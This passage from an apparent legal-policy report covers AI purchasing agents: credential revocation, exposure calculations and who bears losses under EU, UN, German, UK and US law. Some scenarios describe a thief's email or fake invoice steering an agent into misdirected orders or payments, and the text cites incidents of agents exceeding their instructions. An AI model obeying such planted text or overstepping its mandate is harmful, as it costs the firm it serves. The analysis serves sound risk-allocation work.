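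When the status is unavailable, King and colleagues suggest rejecting credentials where the stakes are high. Where the stakes are lower, a relying party could accept them, keep a record and check later. For a first order on thirty days' credit, the supplier should probably wait, since an hour's delay rarely matters for an order of bearings.

Short-lived credentials spare the supplier these checks but make the agent depend on the issuer. King and colleagues recommend renewing a credential after 50% to 75% of its lifetime. A ten-minute credential then has two and a half to five minutes left, so a longer outage at the issuer could stop every agent it serves. A 24-hour credential would have at least six hours left. Ten-minute credentials also mean more work for the issuer, since an agent that renews halfway through each one makes 288 requests a day, compared with two for 24-hour credentials.

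King and colleagues aim for credentials that last hours or days and access tokens that last minutes to hours. They also require a way to revoke a credential early in an emergency. The purchasing agent could sensibly use a daily identity credential, a status list for revoking it in an emergency, and a much shorter-lived permission to buy.

### What an agent can order before the stop takes effect

The value at risk depends on how fast the agent orders:

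exposure = orders per hour × average order value × delay in hours

Suppose an agent places 20 orders an hour at €500 each. During a one-hour delay, it can commit the manufacturer to €10,000 of orders. During a ten-minute delay, it would place three or four orders, worth about €1,667 on average.

| Delay | Example | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | A ten-minute credential that the agent has just renewed | about €1,667 |
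| 15 minutes | The same, if the supplier's clock is five minutes slow | €2,500 |
| 1 hour | A status list that the supplier downloads hourly | €10,000 |
| 24 hours | The longest time a qualified issuer may take to publish a revocation | €240,000 |

King and colleagues advise relying parties to tolerate a difference of about five minutes between clocks. When lifetimes are very short, this tolerance makes up a large part of the delay.

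The delays also add up. If the issuer takes three hours to publish a revocation and the supplier downloads the list an hour later, the exposure lasts four hours and reaches €40,000. Somebody also has to notice the problem before the revocation can begin. If a thief misleads the agent at 6 p.m. on Friday and the purchasing manager finds out at 8 a.m. on Monday, 62 hours have passed and the exposure is already €620,000. Cutting the status delay from an hour to ten minutes would hardly reduce that exposure.

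A limit on total spending protects the manufacturer even when nobody is watching:

exposure = min(orders per hour × average order value × delay, remaining budget)

If the agent had €10,000 left to spend for the month, it could do no more damage over the weekend than in one hour. This works only if something enforces the monthly total, such as the signed ledger approvals described earlier. If suppliers ask for a fresh approval with every order, the manufacturer can also stop the agent almost immediately by no longer issuing approvals. It doesn't need to wait for the issuer to publish anything, and it can resume approvals later, which makes up for the missing suspension rule.

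### Work that outlives a revoked credential

When the manufacturer revokes the purchasing agent's mandate, any helpers working for the agent should stop. A helper's mandate may not outlast its parent mandate, and revocation ends the parent early. If the manufacturer revokes the parent on 10 December, the helper's mandate ends that day too, even if it shows an expiry date of 18 December. A supplier therefore has to check the status of every mandate in the chain, because the helper's own mandate may still look valid. A helper that also has a separate mandate directly from the manufacturer can continue under that one.

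Revoking a certificate does not invalidate the seals on finished orders, because under Articles 32 and 40 of the regulation, a qualified seal remains valid if its certificate was valid at the time of sealing. If the manufacturer's system sealed the bearings order on Monday and the firm revoked the certificate on Tuesday, the seal is still valid. Without this rule, a buyer could cast doubt on its old orders by revoking its certificate.

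The time of sealing matters under this rule because a thief with a stolen key could backdate an order. A qualified time stamp helps because its date and time are legally presumed to be accurate. A supplier can also keep its own record of when the order arrived and what the status check showed.

Firms often discover that a key was stolen only days later. Under eIDAS, a certificate loses its validity from the moment of revocation, so if a thief steals a key on Monday and the firm revokes the certificate on Wednesday, orders forged on Tuesday carry formally valid seals. OpenID Federation lets a member publish its old keys so that others can still check past chains, and record an earlier time from which they must treat a key as revoked. A scheme for AI agents should allow this too, although suppliers would need some protection against a firm that backdates a revocation to escape a bad purchase.

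What should happen to unfinished work therefore depends on the reason for the revocation:

| Work in progress | Routine change, such as replacing the agent | Suspected theft or manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted order, not yet shipped | Goes ahead | Waits until a person at the firm confirms it |
| Order under negotiation | Needs a new mandate | Stops |
| Helper's task | Stops, unless the helper has its own mandate from the firm | Stops, including any task under a separate mandate, until someone has checked the helper |
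| Delivery, return or complaint | Another agent or an employee takes over | An employee takes over |

The supplier can follow these rules only if it knows the reason for a revocation, so the notice should at least distinguish a routine change from a security problem. OpenID Federation has reason codes for revoked keys, including "compromised" and "superseded", but members don't have to give one.

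## Liability when a credential or an agent fails

Suppose the German supplier has checked the Portuguese manufacturer's credential and the agent's mandate, and shipped €12,000 of bearings. The manufacturer then refuses to pay. Contract law determines whether the manufacturer owes the price. If the manufacturer doesn't owe it, eIDAS may give the supplier a claim against one of the organisations behind the credential.

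### The three liable parties in Article 11

Article 11 of the European Union's regulation covers national eIDs and makes three parties liable:

- The country that notified the eID scheme is liable if it attaches identity data to the wrong person, or if the online check of the eID is unavailable.
- The issuer is liable if it gives the eID to somebody other than the person the data describe.
- The operator of the login procedure is liable if the procedure works incorrectly, for example if it accepts a wrong PIN.

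Portugal makes the mistake if its records attach the manufacturer's registration number to a different firm, while the issuer makes the mistake if the records are right but it gives the manufacturer's eID to a fraudster.

Each party is liable only if it acted intentionally or negligently, and only for damage in a cross-border transaction. National liability law governs the details, and the preamble to the 2014 regulation gives the burden of proof as an example. An issuer that carried out every required check but was still deceived by an excellent forgery would probably owe nothing. A credential at assurance level low therefore gives an injured party a weaker claim, because its issuer promised fewer checks and so has fewer duties to breach.

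Article 11 also applies to EU wallets, with the necessary changes, but it is unclear what those changes are. Article 11 defines liability by reference to duties in Article 7, but the regulation exempts wallets from Article 7. Courts will probably use the similar duties in Article 5a instead, which require the identity data to represent the user uniquely and to be linked to the user's wallet.

The article doesn't affect what the manufacturer and supplier owe each other under national law. It also doesn't cover the agent's own key or mandate, because an AI agent can't have an eID.

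### Proving fault under Article 13

Article 13 covers trust service providers, such as companies that issue seal certificates and attestations of attributes. They too are liable only for intentional or negligent breaches of the regulation, but the article specifies who has to prove fault.

| Liable party | Failure | Who must prove or disprove fault |
|---|---|---|
| Notifying country | Wrong identity data, or no working online check | National law decides |
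| eID issuer | eID given to the wrong person | National law decides |
| Operator of the login procedure | Faulty login procedure | National law decides |
| Non-qualified trust service provider | Any breach of the regulation | The person claiming damages must prove it |
| Qualified trust service provider | Any breach of the regulation | The provider must disprove it |

The last rule helps the supplier a great deal, because the provider holds the evidence of what happened during enrolment. But the presumption covers only fault, so the supplier must still show that the provider broke a rule and that the breach caused the loss.

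A provider can limit how others may use its service. It isn't liable for damage from use beyond those limits if it informs its customers of them in advance and third parties can recognise them. If a provider marks an attestation as valid for orders up to €5,000, a supplier that relies on it for a €12,000 order can't recover the loss from the provider. The limit has to be somewhere the supplier's software will find it, so a sentence deep in the provider's terms of service would probably not be enough.

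Article 13 doesn't cover trust services that only a defined group of participants uses under an agreement, because Article 2(2) excludes them from the regulation. If an online trading portal issues its own agent credentials for use only among its members, the members have to write their own liability rules.

### When an agent's order binds the firm

Before anyone claims damages from an issuer, a court would ask whether the manufacturer and the supplier have a contract. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2026) listed Germany and Portugal as parties to the UN convention on the international sale of goods in September. The convention applies to sales between businesses in the two countries unless those businesses exclude it. Under Article 8, an order generally means what a reasonable supplier would take it to mean, unless the supplier knew or must have known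 that the buyer intended something else. National law determines whether a representative had authority and whether a mistake makes a contract invalid, because the convention doesn't cover those points.

The convention dates from 1980 and has no rules on software that places orders by itself. A newer text does. The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL (2025) published with a guide for legislators, contains these rules:

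- A contract isn't invalid merely because no human reviewed the order.
- If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose action it was, that procedure applies.
- Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected.
- A firm can't escape the legal consequences of breaking a rule merely because it used an automated system.

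The guide suggests identifying the user by looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The manufacturer meets all three criteria, even if another company hosts the agent. The guide describes automated systems as tools with no will of their own and leaves liability to other laws.

Article 8 of the model law adds an exception that countries can choose to adopt. It prevents the supplier from relying on the agent's action if the manufacturer could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew or should have known that the manufacturer didn't expect it. The exception covers programming errors, interference by third parties, and surprising output from a system that works as designed.

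UNCITRAL adopted the model law in July 2024, but it has no force until a country enacts it. The September overview has no column for it, which suggests that UNCITRAL had recorded no enactments. Courts therefore still work with older law, and they have been reluctant to let firms blame their software. In a 2024 decision cited by Blycha and colleagues, a British Columbia tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. But that case was about misleading information, not whether software had concluded a contract.

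A closer precedent is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's trading program sold at around 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades and argued that they rested on a mistake. The court found that the programmer had not known of the mistake, so it upheld the contracts. The program was deterministic: the same input always produced the same output. It is harder to infer a programmer's intentions from an AI agent, and UNCITRAL's drafters considered a rule on this before leaving it to judges.

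In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act can bind users to contracts that software concludes for them. The act makes an exception for individuals who had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. A company like the manufacturer couldn't rely on that exception.

### Five failures in the bearings order

The likely outcomes below assume that German law fills the gaps in the sales convention, as is usual when the seller is in Germany, and that the parties have no special agreement.

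| Failure | Who probably bears the loss | Main rule | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer enrols a fraudster as the manufacturer | Supplier, unless the issuer was at fault | Article 11 for an eID, Article 13 for an attestation | Whether national law compensates purely financial loss |
| Thief signs with a stolen key | Supplier, in most cases | National law on using another's name | How well a firm must protect an agent's key |
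| Supplier accepts an expired mandate | Supplier | National law on authority | Whether rules for human representatives apply |
| Agent places a foolish order within its mandate | Manufacturer | Contract attribution | Whether the agent's developer must reimburse it |
| Thief's email misleads the agent | Manufacturer, unless the supplier should have noticed | Contract attribution and mistake | Whether firms must expect such attacks |

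#### The wrong firm

If a fraudster persuades an issuer to enrol them as the manufacturer, then uses an agent to order bearings for delivery to a rented warehouse, the real manufacturer owes nothing because it had no part in the order. The fraudster owes the money but has probably disappeared, so the supplier's best hope is to recover it from the issuer. The supplier has a better chance if the credential was a qualified attestation rather than an eID, because a qualified provider has to prove it wasn't negligent.

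Even a negligent issuer might not have to pay, because German tort law usually doesn't compensate purely financial loss, without injury or property damage, unless a specific rule protects the claimant. A court would have to decide whether the eIDAS articles protect the supplier in this way. It might also reduce the damages if the supplier ignored a suspicious delivery address.

#### The stolen key

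If a thief copies the agent's key and signs an order, the signature is genuine but the manufacturer didn't place the order. The new model law doesn't help here, since its attribution rule, according to UNCITRAL's guide, isn't about verifying who sent a message. UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce is more useful, because in some cases it lets a recipient rely on a message even if an unauthorised person sent it, for example where the recipient correctly followed an agreed checking procedure. But the overview doesn't list Germany or Portugal as having enacted it.

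In 2011, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the owner of an eBay account wasn't bound by an offer someone else had placed through it, although the owner had not protected the password properly. By that reasoning, a careless manufacturer wouldn't owe the price of the bearings, though it might owe damages. The supplier could reply that a qualified seal is much better evidence than an eBay password and that the law presumes its origin to be correct. The manufacturer would then have to prove the theft.

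A late revocation can shift the loss again. If the manufacturer reports the theft on Monday morning and a qualified provider still hasn't published the revocation by Wednesday, the provider has missed its 24-hour deadline. The supplier could then claim from the provider for an order the supplier had accepted on Wednesday.

#### The expired mandate

Suppose the agent's mandate expired on 30 November and the supplier accepts it on 4 December because its software doesn't check dates. The supplier could easily have avoided the error. If the mandate came from an EU wallet, Article 5b of the EU's regulation expressly makes the relying party, here the supplier, responsible for validating it. The issuer can also point out that the expiry date was visible.

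The loss may be small. If the manufacturer received the bearings at its factory and needs them, it can approve the order afterwards. Otherwise the supplier takes them back and pays for the transport.

The case is harder if the manufacturer withdrew the mandate early but told only its own staff. German law protects a business that relies on an authority it was told about, until it learns or should have learned that the authority has ended. The legislature wrote this rule for human representatives. If the agent is only a tool, the order is the manufacturer's own act and the mandate is a notice to suppliers about the agent's limits. Either way, a supplier that overlooked a printed expiry date would struggle to argue that its reliance on the mandate was reasonable.

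#### The foolish order

The agent misreads the stock figures and orders ten times as many bearings as the manufacturer needs, but the order is within the agent's mandate. The manufacturer has to pay because the order came from its own system and the supplier had no reason to think that €12,000 of bearings was too much for a factory. Under German law, a buyer can sometimes cancel a contract because it misstated what it wanted, but not because it misjudged how much it needed.

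The optional exception in the model law wouldn't change this, because the supplier neither knew nor should have known about the error. The exception might change the outcome if the agent had offered €12,000 for bearings that the supplier advertises for €120. A supplier that notices such a mistake and accepts the order without pointing it out risks a court refusing to enforce the contract.

#### The deceptive email

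In the last case, the thief's email about a new warehouse led the agent to order bearings to be delivered to the thief's address. Because the order came from the manufacturer's own system, a court would probably start from the position that the manufacturer owes the price, even though it never received the goods.

The manufacturer could argue that it didn't expect the order and that the supplier should have been suspicious of an address that appears in no register. Under the optional exception, it would have to establish both points, and the first may be harder. Blycha and colleagues argue that published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions make that kind of harm foreseeable, even if nobody could predict the exact sequence of events. Their argument concerns negligence, but a supplier could also use it here, because a firm that lets an agent read strangers' emails can reasonably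 expect somebody to try to mislead the agent.

The second point depends on what suppliers normally check. If most suppliers phone a new customer before shipping to an unfamiliar address, a supplier that didn't is in a weak position. As automated sales become common, courts may expect fewer phone calls and more automatic checks against registers.

### Claims against the agent's developer

A manufacturer that has to pay for a foolish order will want its money back from whoever built the agent or rents out the model. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) finds that US law divides risk between banks and their customers clearly enough, but doesn't resolve disputes between users and providers when an agent allegedly exceeds its authority. UNCITRAL's model law also leaves such claims to other law.

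The outcome therefore depends on the contract, which the developer usually writes. Suppose the manufacturer pays €200 a month for the agent and the contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. The manufacturer could then recover at most €2,400, a fifth of the order's value. Such a limit may be unenforceable under national law, for instance if the developer acted intentionally.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, will not help the manufacturer either. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI systems. Injured people will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was negligent. Blycha and colleagues note that a court assessing defects must consider whether a product can continue to learn after its release.

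However, only natural persons can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury, loss of data and damage to property, except property used exclusively for professional purposes. An unwanted €12,000 invoice is a purely financial loss, so even a consumer whose shopping agent wasted that amount would have no claim. If an agent controlling a forklift injured a warehouse worker, the worker could claim.

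A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have covered a wider range of losses. It was meant to make negligence easier to prove in claims involving AI, and both companies and individuals could have used it. In some cases, a court could have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output, or ordered the disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year.

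The withdrawal probably makes little difference to the bearings order, because the proposal covered only non-contractual claims and the manufacturer's main claim against the developer is contractual. A purchasing agent would also be unlikely to count as high-risk. For systems that are not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered it excessively difficult to prove the causal link.

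### When the agent also pays

The bearings order largely avoids payment law because the manufacturer pays by invoice. But if the agent also pays the invoices, a thief could send it a fake invoice listing the thief's bank account.

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. The bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A payer whose card or login details were stolen bears at most €50 of the loss, unless they acted fraudulently or were grossly negligent. A company can agree with its bank to drop this limit and the rule that the bank must prove authorisation.

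If a thief steals the manufacturer's banking login and makes the payment, it is unauthorised. If the manufacturer's agent treats the fake invoice as genuine and pays it with valid permission, the payment is probably authorised and the bank doesn't have to refund it. If the agent exceeds a limit that the manufacturer set but never told the bank about, it is less clear whether the payment is authorised, because the bank received consent in the agreed form but the manufacturer never agreed to this payment.

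Giving an agent the login creates another risk. GLEIF notes that contracts with payment providers often forbid customers to share their login details, so the bank could argue that the manufacturer was grossly negligent. PSD2 also requires strong customer authentication, a two-factor check, for many payments. According to Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation*, agents challenge the assumptions behind this check, as they challenge those behind an eIDAS login.

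Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before a transfer in euros and warn the payer if they don't match. This should stop many payments on fake invoices unless the agent dismisses the warning, in which case the manufacturer will probably bear the loss. Parliament and the Council agreed in November 2025 on a regulation to replace PSD2, but PSD2 still applies because the new rules have a transition period.

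The UK divides the loss differently. Banks there must reimburse most consumers whom fraudsters trick into authorising a payment. The sending and receiving payment providers each pay half, up to a total of £85,000, according to Freshfields (2026). The law firm warns that providers could face large losses if the same approach applied to agents, because agents can authorise many payments very quickly.

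For business transfers in the United States, Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook* (2025) points to Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code and to the law of agency. Under Article 4A, a bank that follows a commercially reasonable security procedure agreed with its customer can often treat a payment order as the customer's, even if a fraudster sent it. The procedure a customer accepts when opening an account can therefore determine who bears a later loss.

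### Hardjono's five parties

Thomas Hardjono, a researcher at MIT, described the problem at a workshop that GLEIF held with a payments company in April. A typical agent payment involves five parties, each with its own legal and financial obligations:

1. the consumer
2. the company that provides the AI
3. the cloud provider on whose computers the agent runs
4. the start-up that gives the agent access to a payment system
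5. the bank that holds the account

Hardjono argues that when an agent starts the payment, nobody knows by default what each party owes. If money is lost, any of them could have caused it. The consumer may have given careless instructions, or the AI provider may have released a model that is easy to mislead. The cloud provider may have let someone steal a key. The start-up may have forwarded a payment without checking the mandate, or the bank may have missed a warning sign. Several of these failures can happen at once, and each party can blame another.

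The manufacturer takes the consumer's place in the bearings example, but the list still omits the German supplier and the issuer of the firm's credential. A cross-border sale could therefore involve seven parties in at least two countries. David Tilbury, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, counts four parties in a consumer payment: the usual consumer, payment provider and merchant, plus the model's developer. He adds that there is currently no guidance on how to divide liability when an agent is involved.

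Hardjono suggested using GLEIF's verifiable company identifier, the vLEI, to connect an agent's activity to a legal entity. The supplier would then know whom to sue for the price. The identifier wouldn't settle how that company shares the loss with its AI provider, its cloud provider and its bank.

### Missing evidence or missing rules

GLEIF believes that existing law can allocate liability and that the main task is to produce better evidence of who authorised what. Its paper cites the legal scholar Chris Reed, who argues that contractual rules should normally resolve questions about an agent's authority, and a group of practising lawyers who expect courts to look first at the agent's terms of service. A law firm quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, but They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* expects courts to apply "functional attribution", treating an agent's authorised transaction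 as the user's own.

If this is right, the parties mostly need good records. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes an "evidence envelope" for each payment that would tie together:

- the mandate and the budget
- the counterparty's identity and the quote
- the version of the company's policy in force at the time
- the payment and the receipt for the service
- the later reconciliation of accounts, and any decision to involve a human

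*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, the 2025 paper that Hardjono co-wrote, compares a verifiable chain of authority to a security procedure that both parties have agreed on. UNCITRAL's first attribution rule and US payment law both call for such a procedure.

Blycha and colleagues disagree that existing legal processes are sufficient. Courts act slowly and only after harm has occurred, while agents can cause losses in several organisations within minutes. They also see strict liability, under which a firm would pay for harm its agent caused even if the firm was not at fault, as an open question. They warn that firms might avoid using agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

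Vaughn, in *AAA Warns Existing Law Cannot Handle Agent Commerce*, reports that the American Arbitration Association considers contract and agency law ill-equipped for autonomous agents and expects courts to impose their own rules. The association sells dispute resolution, so it benefits if companies don't wait for the courts. Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* finds it unclear under US law whether the user, the developer, the company that offers the agent or the merchant is responsible for an incorrect agent payment. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) records that no legally recognised framework exists for delegating payment authority to an AI agent that isn't a legal person.

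The two camps disagree less than they appear to. The registry that Blycha and colleagues propose would mainly produce evidence of who is responsible for an agent and which rules applied when it acted. Much of the disagreement is about whether the state or private companies should create that evidence.

One way to test GLEIF's view is to imagine a complete record of each of the five failures. The wrong enrolment, the stolen key and the expired mandate become much easier to decide, because the court can see who skipped which check and apply fairly ordinary rules. Liability for the foolish order is also clear between the manufacturer and the supplier.

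The deceptive email case is hard to resolve even if everybody agrees on the facts. The agent worked as designed, the supplier made the usual checks, and the thief is gone. Under existing law, a court would have to decide which of two honest firms should lose €12,000, but the firms can't reliably predict its decision when they set their prices or buy insurance. They need a rule as well as better records, and they don't have to wait for a legislature to write one.

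### Allocating loss by contract

A trading portal could make liability rules a condition of membership. The model law supports this, because UNCITRAL's guide says that the parties can agree on an attribution procedure through a platform's rules. A portal for industrial parts might choose these:

| Failure | Who pays under the portal's rules |
|---|---|
| Wrong firm enrolled | Issuer, up to €100,000 for each wrong enrolment |
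| Stolen key | Manufacturer until it reports the theft, then the portal |
| Expired mandate | Supplier |
| Foolish order within the mandate | Manufacturer |
| Deceptive text | Manufacturer and supplier half each, unless one of them skipped a required check |

In the case of the deceptive email, each firm would lose €6,000 if both had followed the rules. If the supplier had failed to compare the delivery address with the register, it would lose the full €12,000. The rule gives both sides a reason to make the checks they can make easily. Splitting the loss equally is somewhat arbitrary, but firms can plan for it. The manufacturer also bears the losses from a stolen key until it reports the theft. This is stricter than the court's approach in the eBay case, but it encourages quick reports.

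A cap makes an issuer's risk easier to insure, but it can leave victims only partly compensated when many claims arise from one mistake. Suppose a wrongly enrolled fraudster orders €12,000 of bearings from each of 20 suppliers. The losses total €240,000, but the issuer pays only the €100,000 cap, so each supplier gets €5,000. The portal could reduce the shortfall by also limiting how much a newly enrolled firm can order on credit.

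Scheme rules bind only those who agreed to them. If the supplier isn't a member, the issuer can't simply invoke the portal's cap against it. Article 13 lets trust service providers limit the use of their services, but doesn't expressly let them limit the damages they owe to third parties for permitted use. Whether they can depends on national law. Even members may have further claims. Goodwin notes that following a card network's rules will probably protect a company from the network's fines, but not from customers' claims that the agent exceeded its authority.

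Agent developers could also accept part of the risk. Freshfields advises financial institutions to consider sharing risk with them by contract while regulation remains uncertain. A large bank can negotiate such a clause, but a small manufacturer will more likely have to accept the developer's standard terms. A portal or trade association might therefore have to negotiate for its members.

Someone must also be able to cover the loss. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) uses the example of software that books restaurant tables. If nobody turns up and no one has guaranteed the booking financially, the restaurant can turn only to the agent's developer, if it can identify them. A card deposit solves this for restaurants. For a sale on thirty days' credit, the supplier could ask for a bank guarantee or buy trade credit insurance, which covers the supplier when customers fail to pay. But insurers often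 don't pay while the customer disputes the debt, and a manufacturer whose agent was misled would dispute it.

Insurance written specifically for agents would have to cover disputed orders. The basic calculation is simple:

expected loss per order = probability of a loss × average loss

If one order in 1,000 led to a loss of €12,000, the expected loss would be €12 per order. The insurer would add its costs and a profit to set the premium. A supplier that makes a profit of several hundred euros on each order could afford the premium.

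The calculation works well only if losses are independent. An IMF note on agent payments lists correlated behaviour among agents as a risk, and a single planted text could cause it. On a portal with 10,000 orders a day, the insurer would expect ten losses a day, or €120,000. If one attack misled 500 agents in a day, the losses would reach €6 million, 50 times as much. An insurer would probably cap its total payout for a single attack or charge more when too many customers use the same model. It would then need to know which model each agent runs, which a supplier usually doesn't need to know.
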